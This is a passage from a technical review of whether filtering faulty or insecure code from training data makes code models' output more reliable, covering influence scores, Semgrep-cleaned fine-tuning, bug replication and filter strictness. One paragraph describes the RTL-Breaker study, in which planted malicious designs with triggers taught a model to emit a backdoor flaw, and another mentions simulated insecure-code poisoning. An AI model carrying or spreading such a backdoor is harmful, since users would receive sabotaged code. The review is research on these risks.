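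The researchers trained a model with about 1 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of code. They then calculated the influence of 20,000 files outside its training data, 2,000 from each of ten languages, on seven tasks. The tasks were HumanEval in Python, Java and C++, MBPP, the data science benchmark DS-1000, a set of database queries, and CrossCodeEval, in which a model completes a line of code using information from other files.

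Most scores were close to zero. For HumanEval in Python, the average Python file scored −0.0003, with a standard deviation of 0.001. Python files were no more helpful on average than files in other languages, but their scores varied more, so they included some of the most helpful and most harmful files. Selection could therefore matter a lot if developers could identify the helpful files.

To check the scores, the researchers trained the model further on either the 10,000 files with the highest influence or the 10,000 with the lowest. Over five repetitions, the high-influence files led to better results on most tasks. This confirms that the scores are informative, but the researchers had calculated influence using problems from the same benchmarks they used for testing. The experiment therefore shows that files can be selected to improve results on a particular test, as we would expect if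 the gains came from code that resembles the tests.

Neither perplexity nor GPT-4o's grades for educational value picked out the helpful files. When the researchers grouped files by perplexity, most groups had an average influence between −0.0004 and 0. The pattern also varied by task. Influence rose with perplexity on MBPP, but on DS-1000 it rose at first and then slowly fell. Files with higher grades tended to have slightly lower influence overall, although the reverse was true for HumanEval in Java.

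These results are evidence against perplexity and grades as measures of usefulness, but they also complicate the claim that the gains come from code that resembles the tests. The influence score directly measures how much a file helps with benchmark solutions. If grades for educational value raise pass@1 by picking files that resemble the benchmark, highly graded files should have higher influence, but in this sample they generally didn't.

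The study did not train models on files selected by perplexity or by grade, so it can't show whether those filters work. A single training step may not reveal the effect of training on billions of tokens of similar code. Up to 90 per cent of the files received a grade of 1 or 2, which left few good examples, and the sample gave assembly code and Markdown as much weight as Python. The HumanEval reference solutions came from a 34-billion-parameter model, and the researchers acknowledge that some may be wrong. A file could therefore score highly partly because it helped the model predict a wrong solution.

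### When a helpful file is harmful elsewhere

The clearest result of the influence study is that a file's influence depends on the task. The researchers ranked the 20,000 files by their influence on each task and compared the rankings. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are opposite. The rankings for the three versions of HumanEval, which contain the same problems in different languages, had correlations above 0.5 with each other. The ranking for DS-1000 had negative correlations with all three, of −0.11, −0.38 and −0.26.

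Some files that help a model solve HumanEval problems therefore make it worse at data analysis, even though DS-1000 and one of the HumanEval versions both use Python. MBPP and the Python version of HumanEval also showed no notable correlation, which would help explain why several filters in this and the previous section raised the score on one but not the other. This lack of correlation is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single quality, such as soundness, makes a file useful for every task.

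Usefulness also changed during training. The ranking after 20 billion tokens had a correlation of only 0.26 with the ranking after 100 billion, compared with 0.69 between 80 and 100 billion. A filter that gives each file one permanent grade can't account for these changes, although strongly negative scores were fairly consistent.

Calculating influence for a whole corpus would require a training step and a test for every file, so the researchers trained a smaller model to predict the scores. They used its predictions to choose training data in five rounds of 20 billion tokens. The predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.16 at most, and the resulting model was not significantly better than one trained on random files.

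Zhang and Wang (2025), in *FINDR*, had more success with a fast selector for code that matches a particular task. They report that pretraining Google's Gemma model on the 2 per cent of the data that the selector chose improved its performance by over 29 per cent on both Python and database queries. In Python, it also did 10 per cent better than CodeGemma, which had trained on 300 times as many examples. Because the selector targeted the same kind of task, these gains are better evidence for matching data to a task than for removing bad code.

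### Short files for short problems

File length is a simpler way to test resemblance, because measuring it doesn't require a model. In *Brevity is the soul of wit*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that the longest 2 per cent of Python files in The Stack, an older collection, held 20 per cent of all tokens. The longest file was a list of names and phone numbers. Another long file was a hangman game that repeated essentially the same condition thousands of times instead of using a loop.

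Singh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, a general language model with 7 billion parameters, on versions of this corpus without the longest files. The strictest version dropped half of all tokens, leaving no file longer than about 3,600 tokens. They repeated every experiment on three random halves of the corpus to estimate the noise. After 8,000 training steps, or about 10 billion tokens, models trained on the strictest version scored 3.5 points higher on HumanEval and 1.5 points higher on MBPP than models trained without pruning, but this advantage had disappeared after 16,000 steps.

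Singh and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted Python files they hadn't trained on. The model trained on the shortest files had better benchmark scores but was generally worse at predicting long files, and later in training its predictions deteriorated for files of every length. They warn that HumanEval and MBPP test only short pieces of code, so scores on them could overstate the benefit of removing long files.

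The study's evidence is limited because it comes from fine-tuning a model rather than pretraining one, and the study suggests that long, repetitive files may be useful earlier in training. A model that predicts long files poorly also doesn't necessarily write faulty long programs, particularly if some of those files are lists of phone numbers. The study proposes that developers who want good long examples could join related files from the same repository.

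The study also casts doubt on SCIP, the filter from the previous section that discards files partly because their embeddings lie far from the centre of a cluster. Singh and colleagues found that the embeddings of short files sit close together while those of long files are spread out, so this rule often amounts to removing long files. In their experiments, removing long files directly worked at least as well as SCIP. Some of SCIP's original gain on HumanEval may therefore have come from training on shorter files, whether or not those files contained fewer mistakes.

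### Puzzles and ordinary software

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) directly tests what happens when developers select ordinary text to match benchmarks. Its filter keeps web pages similar to examples from ten standard benchmarks, mostly on knowledge, common sense and language. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 66.5 on these benchmarks after training on the selected pages, compared with 64.8 after training on pages chosen by a widely used quality filter. On 39 other tests, the targeted filter led to a lower score than the quality filter, 44.2 compared with 46.3.

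Leaked questions didn't cause the gain, since selecting pages with the benchmarks' training examples worked as well as selecting them with the test questions. Targeting the 39 other tests instead produced a good score on those tests (46.4) and still matched the quality filter on the original ten. A developer can avoid much of the loss by targeting a wide range of tasks. These experiments didn't involve generated code, but developers of code models usually target a narrower range, often just HumanEval and MBPP.

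The closest parallel for code is a comparison of finished models by Wei and colleagues. Phi-1.5, a successor to phi-1 whose developers relied heavily on textbook-like data, scored 31.7 on HumanEval+, against 28.0 for Wei and colleagues' own model. On the more practical BigCodeBench, phi-1.5 scored 14.3 and their model scored 19.4. The two benchmarks therefore ranked the models in opposite orders, but the models differ in more than their data, so this is weak evidence about any one filter.

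The algorithm role in *UltraData-Code* leaves out much of everyday programming, including reading files, querying databases and using frameworks. Many security faults arise in this kind of code. For example, a database query might insert a user's text without checking it, but HumanEval problems have no equivalent. The MD5 function from the first section, which prepares a column of data, would probably not count as an algorithm file either. Training on fewer such files gives a model fewer bad examples of these operations but also fewer good ones, and we can't tell from pass@1 on short puzzles which effect matters more.

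Data processing and web services were also more common among the files that Tu and colleagues' selector scored as most relevant than in the whole pool, so the model still trained on some practical code. Solving more algorithmic problems is a real improvement, since a wrong answer to a short problem is a fault in generated code. A developer who wants a model to write self-contained functions may not care whether the gain comes from sounder files or more suitable ones, but the difference matters a great deal for an assistant that writes web applications. Before adopting such a selector for that purpose, a developer could sensibly test the model on database and framework code, counting insecure patterns as well as failed tests.

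## Does removing faulty code from training make generated code less faulty?

Improta and colleagues trained one copy of a model on ordinary functions and another on the same functions minus the faulty ones. Semgrep, the static analyser described in the first section, found problems in 5.85 per cent of the functions the first copy wrote and 2.16 per cent of those the second wrote. Both copies solved about half of the HumanEval problems, so removing faulty code from training data can make generated code less faulty without changing pass@1. However, the researchers also used Semgrep to filter the training data, rather than perplexity or a quality scorer.

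### One model, two training sets

Improta and colleagues began with about 24 million Python files from The Stack and extracted 73 million functions with descriptions. They removed usage examples and notes on parameters from the descriptions, removed comments from the code, and reformatted every function in the same style. They also dropped tests, placeholders, very long functions and any function whose description contained a link. About 5.5 million functions remained. They used 4,413,130 for training, 551,641 for testing, and another 551,641 for choosing the best version of each model during training.

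Semgrep found at least one problem in 219,723 of the training functions, or 4.98 per cent, and syntax errors in another 0.84 per cent. Just over half of the problems were breaches of good practice. The most common was opening a text file without specifying its character encoding, which can garble the text on another computer. About a fifth of the flagged functions had a security problem, such as a database query open to attack. About 6 per cent had a correctness problem, such as changing a list while looping over it.

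Improta and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of DeepSeek-Coder, a model with 1.3 billion parameters pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, by training them further to write a whole function from its description and first line. One copy trained on all 4.4 million functions, and the other on the 4,156,154 in which Semgrep had found neither a problem nor a syntax error. Each copy then wrote a function for every description in the test set.

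| | Before fine-tuning | Full data | Cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with a Semgrep problem | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Functions with a syntax error | 15.45% | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| HumanEval pass@1 | 39% | 51% | 50% |

Cleaning the data cut the rate of flagged functions by 63 per cent, a 2.7-fold drop, which amounts to about 20,000 fewer flagged functions. Improta and colleagues also report an odds ratio of 6.37, but this does not measure the overall drop. Because both copies of the model answered the same descriptions, the ratio most likely compares the cases in which only one copy wrote a flagged function. If so, only the full-data copy wrote one for about 24,000 descriptions, and only the cleaned-data copy did for about 3,800. Cleaning thus also led to some new problems, though far fewer than it prevented.

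The one-point difference on HumanEval amounts to one or two problems and could easily be chance. With only 164 problems, the benchmark could also miss a real loss of a few points. A big loss is unlikely, though, because on the larger test set both copies reproduced the programmer's original function exactly in about 11 per cent of cases.

Improta and colleagues didn't train a third copy of the model with 257,000 functions removed at random, which would have separated the effect of cleaning from that of having less data. But the cleaned set was only 6 per cent smaller than the full one, and a random cut of that size probably wouldn't have more than halved the number of flagged functions. They also trained only one model on each dataset, so they can't say how much the rates would vary between runs. That matters much less here than it did for the pass@1 gains in earlier sections, because the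 gap is so large.

### Which problems became rarer

A function can have several problems. Semgrep reported 73,251 in the output of the full-data copy and 22,466 in that of the cleaned-data copy. Improta and colleagues give each type's share of these totals, from which one can calculate the counts, here to the nearest ten:

| Type of problem | Full data | Cleaned data | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best practice | 18,390 | 4,620 | 75% |
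| Maintainability | 47,880 | 13,760 | 71% |
| Security | 5,030 | 2,760 | 45% |
| Correctness | 1,880 | 1,280 | 32% |
| All types | 73,251 | 22,466 | 69% |

The total includes a few dozen performance and compatibility problems. Security and correctness problems, the two types that matter most for reliability, fell the least, so a reader who saw only the overall figure of 69 per cent would overestimate how much safer the code had become.

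Maintainability issues dominate the total mainly because of two patterns. In one, the model writes a line like `return self.is_ready` without parentheses. If `is_ready` is a method, the function returns the method itself instead of its result, which is probably a bug. If it is a stored value, the line is fine. It can be impossible to tell which it is from a single function. The other pattern is an `if` statement whose two branches do the same thing.

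Both patterns were rare in the training data. Only about 1 per cent of the training functions had any maintainability problem, yet the copy of the model trained on all the data produced almost nine such problems per hundred functions. Removing the few faulty examples eliminated most of these problems, so even rare faults can be worth removing.

By contrast, removing every known syntax error from the training data lowered the rate of syntax errors in generated code by only a sixteenth. The cleaned data contained none that Semgrep could find, but 6.68 per cent of the functions the model wrote after training on it still had one. Most of these errors must have another source, and Improta and colleagues attribute them to mistakes that such models are known to make when generating code. Many correctness problems may also have another source. The model produced about 1,120 of them before fine-tuning,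 slightly fewer than after training on cleaned data, perhaps because Semgrep had fewer valid functions to check.

The result for security problems lies in between. The model before fine-tuning and the copy fine-tuned on the full data each produced a little over 5,000 of them, and the copy fine-tuned on the cleaned data produced little more than half as many. In the car advertisement example from the first section, the full-data copy used MD5 and the cleaned-data copy used SHA-256.

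None of these counts includes code that simply computes the wrong answer. For example, a function that adds up the wrong column of a table would match none of Semgrep's rules. HumanEval does test for wrong answers, and training on the cleaned data made no measurable difference to HumanEval scores.

### How much carries over to pretraining

Each fine-tuning example could have at most 1,024 tokens, so the full dataset had no more than 4.5 billion, less than a quarter of 1 per cent of the number used in pretraining. This small dataset had a strikingly large effect on the model's output, particularly as the pretraining data probably contained many of the same faults.

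That makes it hard to predict the effect of filtering a pretraining corpus. A model that was never trained on faulty code might be even less likely to produce it. But if recent training has such a strong influence, later training on unfiltered code could bring the faults back. The test also resembled the training data unusually closely, since its descriptions came from the same source and had the same format. Changing an existing application for a programmer is a very different task.

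A more serious limitation is that Semgrep both filtered the training data and checked the generated code. Suppose it detects one way of writing an unsafe database query but misses another. Filtering would remove only the first from the training data, and the model might learn to write the second instead. Semgrep would then report fewer faults even though the code was no safer. The manual check described in the first section doesn't rule this out, because it covered only false alarms. A second analyser with different rules would help, as would tests that attack the generated code.

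*Taught by the Flawed* (2025) reports a similar result from a separate experiment. It also filtered an existing Python corpus with a static analyser, keeping only functions without detectable vulnerabilities. The model trained on these functions wrote code with fewer security issues than a model trained on the unfiltered corpus, and its code was correct about as often. This makes it less likely that Improta and colleagues' result was peculiar to their data. It doesn't show whether filters that never look for vulnerabilities have the same effect.

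### Why a weak filter changes little

A static analyser checks for specific faults, whereas perplexity and quality scores are at best loosely related to them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 files are faulty and a score-based filter drops 100 files, or 10 per cent. If it drops faulty files at twice that rate, it removes 20 per cent of them, or ten. That leaves 40 faulty files out of 900, so the faulty share falls from 5 per cent to 4.4 per cent.

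More generally, if a share f of the files is faulty, the filter drops a share d of all files, and it drops faulty files at r times the average rate, the faulty share afterwards is

f′ = f · (1 − r·d) / (1 − d)

For the same 1,000 files, different values of r give these results:

| Rate for faulty files, relative to average | Faulty files dropped | Sound files dropped | Faulty share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
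| 1 | 5 | 95 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 90 | 4.4% |
| 5 | 25 | 75 | 2.8% |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 0% |

A filter with a rate of 1 is no better than chance at finding faults. The studies of perplexity and quality scorers in earlier sections don't report this rate, but they suggest it is low, because a single bug barely changes a file's perplexity and much of a quality score depends on presentation. For perplexity, a rate of 2 may well be an overestimate.

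Improta and colleagues found that 5.85 per cent of a model's output was flagged when 4.98 per cent of its training functions were flagged, and 2.16 per cent when none were. As a rough estimate, assuming a straight-line relationship, a filter that cut the flagged share of the training functions by a ninth, as in the example, would lower the flagged share of the output from 5.85 to about 5.4 per cent.

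Ordinary benchmarks are too small to reveal such a change. On HumanEval, which has 164 functions, it would mean about nine flagged functions instead of ten. By the simple formula for the standard error, an experimenter would need about 25,000 functions from each model for the difference to reach two standard errors. A weak filter could therefore make generated code slightly more reliable, and a developer who saw no improvement on HumanEval couldn't rule this out.

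The relationship may not be linear. In *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators* (2024), Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues fine-tuned models on datasets with different shares of vulnerable functions. The models generated vulnerable code more often as that share rose, and Improta and colleagues describe the increase as faster than linear. If large corpora behaved the same way, removing a small amount of faulty code would help somewhat more than the estimate suggests. But the experiment simulated an attacker who plants insecure code, and its training sets had fewer than 700 functions, so the same curve may not hold for large corpora.

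### Do models repeat known bugs?

A filter can only prevent faults that a model picks up from its training data. One way to find out how common these are is to give a model the code leading up to a bug that programmers have already fixed, and see whether it writes the buggy version or the fixed one. Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues studied simple bugs of this kind in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (2023).

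In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 546 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of documented Java bugs. They gave each model all the code before the faulty line and compared the first line it wrote with the buggy and corrected versions. In one case, the programmer should have read two shapes, `p1` and `p2`, but read `p1` twice, and GPT-3.5 made the same mistake.

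In 3,822 attempts, the seven models reproduced the corrected line exactly 495 times and the buggy line 415 times. Guo and colleagues sorted the other lines by their similarity to each version, using the average of two measures of how much text two lines share. Including exact matches, 1,054 lines were closer to the correction and 1,043 were closer to the bug.

The exact matches are better evidence than the rest, because Guo and colleagues couldn't run the completed code, and a line that only resembles the buggy version may still work. Ten volunteers who sorted a sample of the lines themselves agreed with the automatic method in 84 per cent of cases. The headline result is that 44.44 per cent of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones, but the reported counts are 415 out of 1,043, or about 40 per cent.

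GPT-4o stood out, since 83 per cent of its buggy lines were exact copies of the original bug. Guo and colleagues take such matches as a sign that the model had memorised the code. To check, they tested GPT-4o on ConDefects, a collection of faults from October 2021 to September 2023 that are less likely to appear in training data:

| Line written by GPT-4o | Defects4J | ConDefects |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the correction | 151 | 212 |
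| Identical to the bug | 152 | 117 |
| Closer to the correction | 26 | 330 |
| Closer to the bug | 32 | 450 |
| Unlike both | 185 | 790 |

On the newer faults, only 117 of the 567 buggy lines (21 per cent) were exact copies of the original bug. Exact copies of the correction also made up a much smaller share of the correct lines. This fits the idea that GPT-4o had memorised both versions of many Defects4J files, although the two collections may differ in other ways that affect exact matches. Where memorisation was less likely, the model wrote the exact correction almost twice as often as the exact bug.

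A model can also make the same mistake as a programmer without having seen it in training. For example, after a line that uses `p1`, a person can easily write `p1` again by mistake, and a model is likely to predict it. Guo and colleagues found that models generally did worse on lines where programmers had introduced bugs. GPT-4 exactly reproduced 30 per cent of comparable lines without a known bug, but only 12 per cent of the corrected versions of buggy lines. As in the work on perplexity, bugs seem to occur where code is hard to predict, and models seem to do badly in the same places as programmers.

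*Model See, Model Do?* (2026) separates these explanations better, because it checks which versions were in the training corpus. For 14 per cent of its pairs of bugs and fixes, the corpus contained only the fix, and for 7 per cent only the bug. For the rest, it contained both or neither. Models wrote the buggy version more often than the fix in every group, and the preference was strongest when the corpus contained only the bug. Training on a bug therefore made a difference, which is encouraging for filtering.

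But models were still more likely to write the bug than the fix when the corpus contained only the fix, and having the fix in the corpus made them only marginally more likely to write it. Removing a buggy line from a corpus would therefore often not stop a model from writing that line. This may be partly due to the choice of bugs, which the study describes as slips that had got past unit tests and perhaps code review. These bugs looked right to programmers, and a model that has learned to write plausible code will tend to write them too.

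### Known vulnerabilities in a cleaned corpus

Even a carefully prepared corpus contains faults whose fixes have long been available. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) looked for such faults in The Stack v2, an open collection of code used for pretraining. They used a fingerprint of each file to look it up in World of Code, an archive of the version histories of nearly all public repositories. If a later version existed anywhere in the archive, they searched the commit message for words such as "fix", "bug" or "error".

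The smaller version of the collection has 87 million files, after its makers removed near-duplicates and files that failed simple rules. About 10 per cent of these files had a later version, and a sample suggests that 14 per cent of those later versions fixed a bug. That is about 1.3 million files with a known correction, or 1.5 per cent of the collection. The search words for bug fixes are imprecise, and three of the 20 changes that Jahanshahi and Mockus checked by hand were not clearly bug fixes.

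They also searched all the notes for CVE numbers, which identify publicly known security vulnerabilities. In the smaller collection, 19,944 files had a later version that fixed such a vulnerability, and the notes mentioned 6,947 different vulnerabilities. This is only about one file in 4,400, but the count leaves out vulnerabilities that programmers fixed without citing a CVE number or that nobody has discovered. By comparison, Semgrep found a possible security problem in about one in a hundred of the functions that Improta and colleagues used for training.

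Copying helps explain why the old versions remain. A programmer copies a file into another project, the original project later fixes a vulnerability in it, and the copy never receives the fix. Some dataset builders keep only the latest version of each repository, but this doesn't remove the old file, because the latest version of the second project still contains it. The median date of the later versions was June 2020, about four years before the collection was released.

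Neither perplexity filters nor model-based scores are well suited to finding these faulty files. A security fix may change only a few lines, so the versions before and after it would usually have similar perplexity and scores. A version history identifies the faulty file directly, but only if someone has found and fixed the fault. More than half of the files in the smaller collection were first versions, and 95 per cent of those had never changed. Jahanshahi and Mockus suspect that hardly anyone uses these unchanged files, in which case the lack of a fix is not evidence that they are sound.

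Jahanshahi and Mockus assume that training on vulnerable files leads to vulnerable output. They didn't train a model to test this, and they acknowledge that direct evidence is lacking. Improta and colleagues provide some direct evidence, but only for patterns in single functions, not for the more complicated vulnerabilities that often receive CVE numbers.

### How much of the evidence is causal?

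The review by He and colleagues covers 114 papers, of which 67 report or discuss a connection between faults in training data and faults in generated code. The reviewers sorted these connections into 101 links between a problem in the data and a problem in the output, and three fifths of the links concern correctness. Fourteen papers link incorrect or outdated training code to incorrect output, and ten link vulnerable training code to security weaknesses.

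These numbers measure how much researchers have written about a link, not how well they have tested it. Some papers changed the training data and observed the result. Others compared finished models, searched a corpus for faults, or offered training data as a likely explanation for faults in the output. The only paper that links poorly structured training code to poorly structured output offers the link as a likely explanation. He and colleagues say that few studies change one property of the data while keeping the model and the way it generates code the same, so they treat the links as associations unless a study isolates a cause.

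The clearest causal evidence in the papers on vulnerabilities comes from deliberate sabotage of training data. As He and colleagues describe it, *RTL-Breaker* (2024) added malicious hardware designs to the training data, each with a particular trigger. The model then produced the planted flaw whenever the trigger appeared in a request. This proves that a model can learn a specific fault from its training data, but it doesn't show how many of the faults in ordinary generated code come from files that nobody sabotaged.

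The fine-tuning experiment by Improta and colleagues is more relevant to that question, but the review lists the paper only under incorrect code, citing the small fall in syntax errors. It doesn't count the much larger falls in security and maintainability problems towards the links for those qualities, so the counts leave out some of the best evidence.

For evidence at a scale closer to pretraining, the review cites the syntax check by Fujii and colleagues and says that removing files that don't compile led to higher correctness. That is generous, because the changes in their final scores were small and mixed. They tested their models on ten benchmarks of code, mathematics and other tasks, none of which measures insecure patterns or other hidden faults in the generated code.

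Counting the faults in generated code would take little extra work, because most of the effort in such an experiment goes into training the models. A team that still has the models could generate 25,000 functions with each and check the output with two static analysers. If the filter had used neither analyser, the comparison would also avoid the main weakness of the fine-tuning experiment.

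## When does stricter filtering stop helping or do harm?

A stricter filter leaves fewer distinct files, so a developer who wants to train on the same number of tokens has to repeat each file more often. A model learns less from a file with each repetition. Stricter filtering therefore stops helping once the gain in file quality no longer outweighs the loss from repetition. It does harm sooner if it removes code needed for training.

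### A pool of 100 billion tokens

Suppose a developer has 100 billion tokens of code and enough compute to train on 200 billion. Without a filter, the model trains on each token twice. Filtering out 10 per cent of the tokens raises this to about 2.2 times for those that remain, and filtering out 80 per cent raises it to ten.

To measure what repetition costs, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models on web text. They fitted this formula to the results:

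D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and D′ is the number of fresh tokens that would help training as much. The constant R*, which they estimated at about 15, describes how slowly repeated tokens lose value. For the strict filter, U is 20 billion and R is 9, so D′ = 20 + 20 × 15 × (1 − e^(−0.6)), or about 155 billion. The table gives token counts in billions and adds a second developer, whose budget allows training on a trillion tokens.

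| | No filter | 10% removed | 80% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct tokens | 100 | 90 | 20 |
| Passes, budget of 200 | 2 | 2.2 | 10 |
| Worth in fresh tokens | 197 | 196 | 155 |
| Passes, budget of 1,000 | 10 | 11.1 | 50 |
| Worth in fresh tokens | 777 | 752 | 309 |

For the first developer, the mild filter has almost no downside, so it helps even if the discarded files are only slightly worse than the rest. For the strict filter to help, the average remaining token has to be worth about 27 per cent more than the average token in the unfiltered pool for the first developer, and two and a half times as much for the second. Under the formula, 20 billion distinct tokens are never worth more than 320 billion fresh ones, however long training lasts.

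These numbers are only a guide, because R* might be different for code and the formula estimates how well a model predicts text, not how many problems it solves. It also underestimates the harm from extreme repetition, since some of the models trained for 44 passes got worse partway through. A few passes do little harm, though. A model with 8.7 billion parameters ended with only 0.5 per cent higher loss after four passes over 44 billion tokens than after one pass over 178 billion.

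Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* that strict filtering helped models that match images with captions when training was short, but did worse than no filtering when training was long. Their filter kept a tenth of 128 million image-caption pairs. When training covered 128 million examples, counting repeats, filtering raised average accuracy by 7.5 points. After about 450 million examples, when the model had gone through the filtered pairs more than 30 times, training on the unfiltered pairs worked better.

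A developer can reduce the harm from repeating data by increasing weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) compared ten passes over a strictly filtered set of web pages with one pass over a set ten times as large. The strict set produced the better model, provided that they increased weight decay. At their largest scale, doubling the penalty raised the score after ten passes from 0.489 to 0.523. But the model had seen each page in the larger set only once, so more passes over that set could still have helped. Fang and colleagues expect a few passes over the larger set to work better when data is much scarcer than compute.

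They also tried a compromise, varying the number of copies of each page according to its quality. When they had about twice as many tokens as they needed, the most effective version included several copies of the highest-quality pages and steadily fewer copies as quality fell. The same method would be easy to apply to graded code.

Good code is likely to run out sooner than good prose. *Scaling Laws for Code: A More Data-Hungry Regime* (2025) found that code models need more training data per parameter than text models, though it covered only one programming language. Training on a trillion tokens of code would take eight passes through the 125 billion filtered tokens in Stack-Edu, compared with 2.2 passes through the unfiltered files.

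Several of the ablations in earlier sections, including those by Wei et al., Tu et al. and Fujii et al., were too short to show the harm from having fewer files, so they measure only the benefit of having better ones.

### Two experiments on code

StepFun, a Chinese company, tested several levels of strictness on code for its model *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026). It modified the filtering rules from *OpenCoder* and counted how many each file broke. Keeping only files with no violations removed too much code, while using no filter left too much noise. Keeping every file with up to six violations gave the best overall benchmark results.

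The appendix that describes this comparison reports no scores for it, so the size of the gain is unknown. The filter also used rules rather than perplexity or a trained scorer, and six violations of one set of rules don't correspond to any particular grade. But the result comes from a fairly large model, with 30 billion parameters, of which it used about 3 billion for each token.

StepFun's developers chose this size because smaller models had given them misleading results. Small models lack the capacity to memorise rare patterns, which biased the experiments in favour of repeating data. If this is generally true, an ablation with a model of about 1 billion parameters will make a strict filter look better than it would be for a large model. Many of the gains in earlier sections came from models of roughly that size.

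A strict filter clearly did harm in an older experiment. In *SantaCoder*, Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on Python, Java and JavaScript. One of their filters kept only files from repositories with at least five GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like and which earlier projects had used as a sign of quality. The filter reduced pass@100, which allows 100 attempts per problem, by 3 to 6 points on translated versions of HumanEval and MBPP in all three languages.

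Ben Allal and colleagues also removed one line from working solutions and asked each model to fill it in. The table shows how often the models reproduced the line exactly, in per cent:

| Files in training | Volume | Java | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 268 GB | 64 | 61 | 42 |
| Five stars or more | 83 GB | 54 | 57 | 37 |
| Neither too few nor too many comments | 216 GB | 62 | 59 | 44 |
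| Enough characters per token | 254 GB | 67 | 65 | 45 |

The last filter removes files that the tokenizer splits into unusually short pieces, such as random strings. It discarded only about 5 per cent of the data, and the model trained on the rest did best in every language. The model trained with the stars filter, which discarded 69 per cent, did worst in Java and Python. In JavaScript, it tied for worst with the model trained using a filter for near-copies, which is not in the table.

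Repetition probably explains only part of the loss. Each model trained on 118 billion tokens. If a token averages 3 to 3.5 characters, the model trained on starred repositories went through its files four or five times, which by the formula above is equivalent to losing just under a tenth of the tokens. The HumanEval scores also diverged early in training, before repetition could have mattered much. Ben Allal and colleagues concluded that the starred files were worse training data.

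They don't explain why. Stars measure the popularity of a whole repository, and a popular framework may contain fewer short, self-contained functions than a student's collection of exercises. If so, the filter made the corpus less like the benchmark, and the models might have done better on other tasks. The experiment is a strong argument against using popularity to measure quality, but a weaker one against strict filters that measure something more relevant.

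### Languages, long files and tests

A filter that uses one threshold for all programming languages can remove too much code in the less common ones, and this loss would hardly affect a HumanEval score. Suppose Perl makes up 1 billion of the 100 billion tokens in the pool, and the strict filter keeps 20 per cent of all tokens but only 5 per cent of the Perl, or 50 million tokens. In ten passes, the model trains on 500 million tokens of Perl, compared with 2 billion without the filter. More passes help only up to a point, since the formula values the repeated files at no more than 800 million fresh tokens.

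Wei and colleagues avoided this by selecting the best files within each language. A developer who does the same still has to decide whether a rare language has enough data for the same cut as Python. If it has only a billion tokens before filtering, a milder cut would be safer.

Filtering web pages for quality can also remove code from the corpus. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) reports that a popular quality filter removes much of the material related to code. Models trained on the filtered pages predicted code less well than models trained on pages chosen for diversity. With a separate code corpus added, the difference was only about 1 per cent, and models trained on the filtered pages still did slightly better than those trained on random ones.

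Stricter filtering can also remove long files, and the model that Singh and colleagues trained on only short files became worse at predicting long ones. Perplexity filters in particular can discard unusual but correct programs. Deduplication has usually removed the copies of a file before a quality filter runs. If only three files in the corpus implement some obscure algorithm, a filter that discards them removes every example of it.

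Tests and configuration files score poorly on many of the usual quality criteria. A test file may repeat the same call with different constants, and *Seed-Coder*'s prompt gives a zero to files that are mostly configuration. But programmers spend a good deal of time writing tests and editing build settings, and a model used as a programming assistant has to do both. Tests are also one of the few places in a repository where a function's correct output appears next to the call. When StepFun's developers built programming tasks for a later stage of training, they accepted only code changes that came with tests.

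HumanEval can't show whether a filter has removed too many test and configuration files, because none of its problems require writing them. A developer would need to measure those skills separately.

### Can a model learn from faulty code?

A model that has never been trained on faulty code might be worse at recognising or repairing it. There is good evidence that training on faulty code helps with repair if the model also sees the correction. StepFun's developers turned code changes from GitHub into 90 billion tokens of training data on finding the right file for a reported problem and editing it. Adding this data late in pretraining and in the following stage consistently improved results on two versions of SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real problems from software projects. Adding another 12 billion tokens based on Python bug fixes further raised the score on one of the two versions.

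*R+R* (2025), a re-examination of systems that repair security vulnerabilities, gives similar evidence. Pretraining a model on a large collection of bug fixes was enough to match the systems' real performance, measured after removing duplicates from the data. In both cases the model was given both the faulty version and the corrected one. A faulty file in an ordinary pretraining corpus comes without a correction or any sign that it is wrong.

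The evidence on such files is less encouraging. *Model See, Model Do?* found that models often repeat the bugs they have trained on. It also compared the probabilities that the models gave to each token in the buggy and fixed versions of a line. The fixed version scored higher on both the lowest and the highest token probability in the line, whichever version had been in the training corpus. On another measure, the buggy version scored higher if the models had trained on only that version. A model may therefore have some ability to tell the versions apart even when it writes the wrong one, but nothing in these results suggests that this ability came from training on bugs.

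Too much faulty code can also teach a model to find faults that aren't there. *PreciseCoder* (2026) describes training models to debug by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it succeeds at a task. All 5,274 original training examples contained a bug. When the researchers added 1,055 sound programs, the models left correct code unchanged more than 70 per cent of the time, the highest rate among models of their size. But their success rate at repairing faulty programs fell from 55.1 to 50.6 per cent for the model with 4 billion parameters, and from 63.9 to 61.3 per cent for the one with 9 billion. The balance between faulty and sound code therefore matters in reinforcement learning, though the experiment doesn't show what the balance should be in pretraining.

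The strongest claim for keeping bad material in pretraining data comes from work on toxic text, and applies to code only by analogy. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) compared models pretrained on clean text with models whose pretraining text was 10 per cent toxic. Methods for suppressing toxic output worked better on the models that had seen toxic text. Without such methods, more toxic text in pretraining led to more toxic output.

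The parallel with code is doubtful. Insults and slurs are fairly easy to distinguish from polite text, so a model can learn toxicity as a distinct feature that developers can later suppress. But a function with a wrong index looks much like a correct one. The parallel might hold for recognisable insecure habits, such as hashing with MD5, but that would need testing on code.

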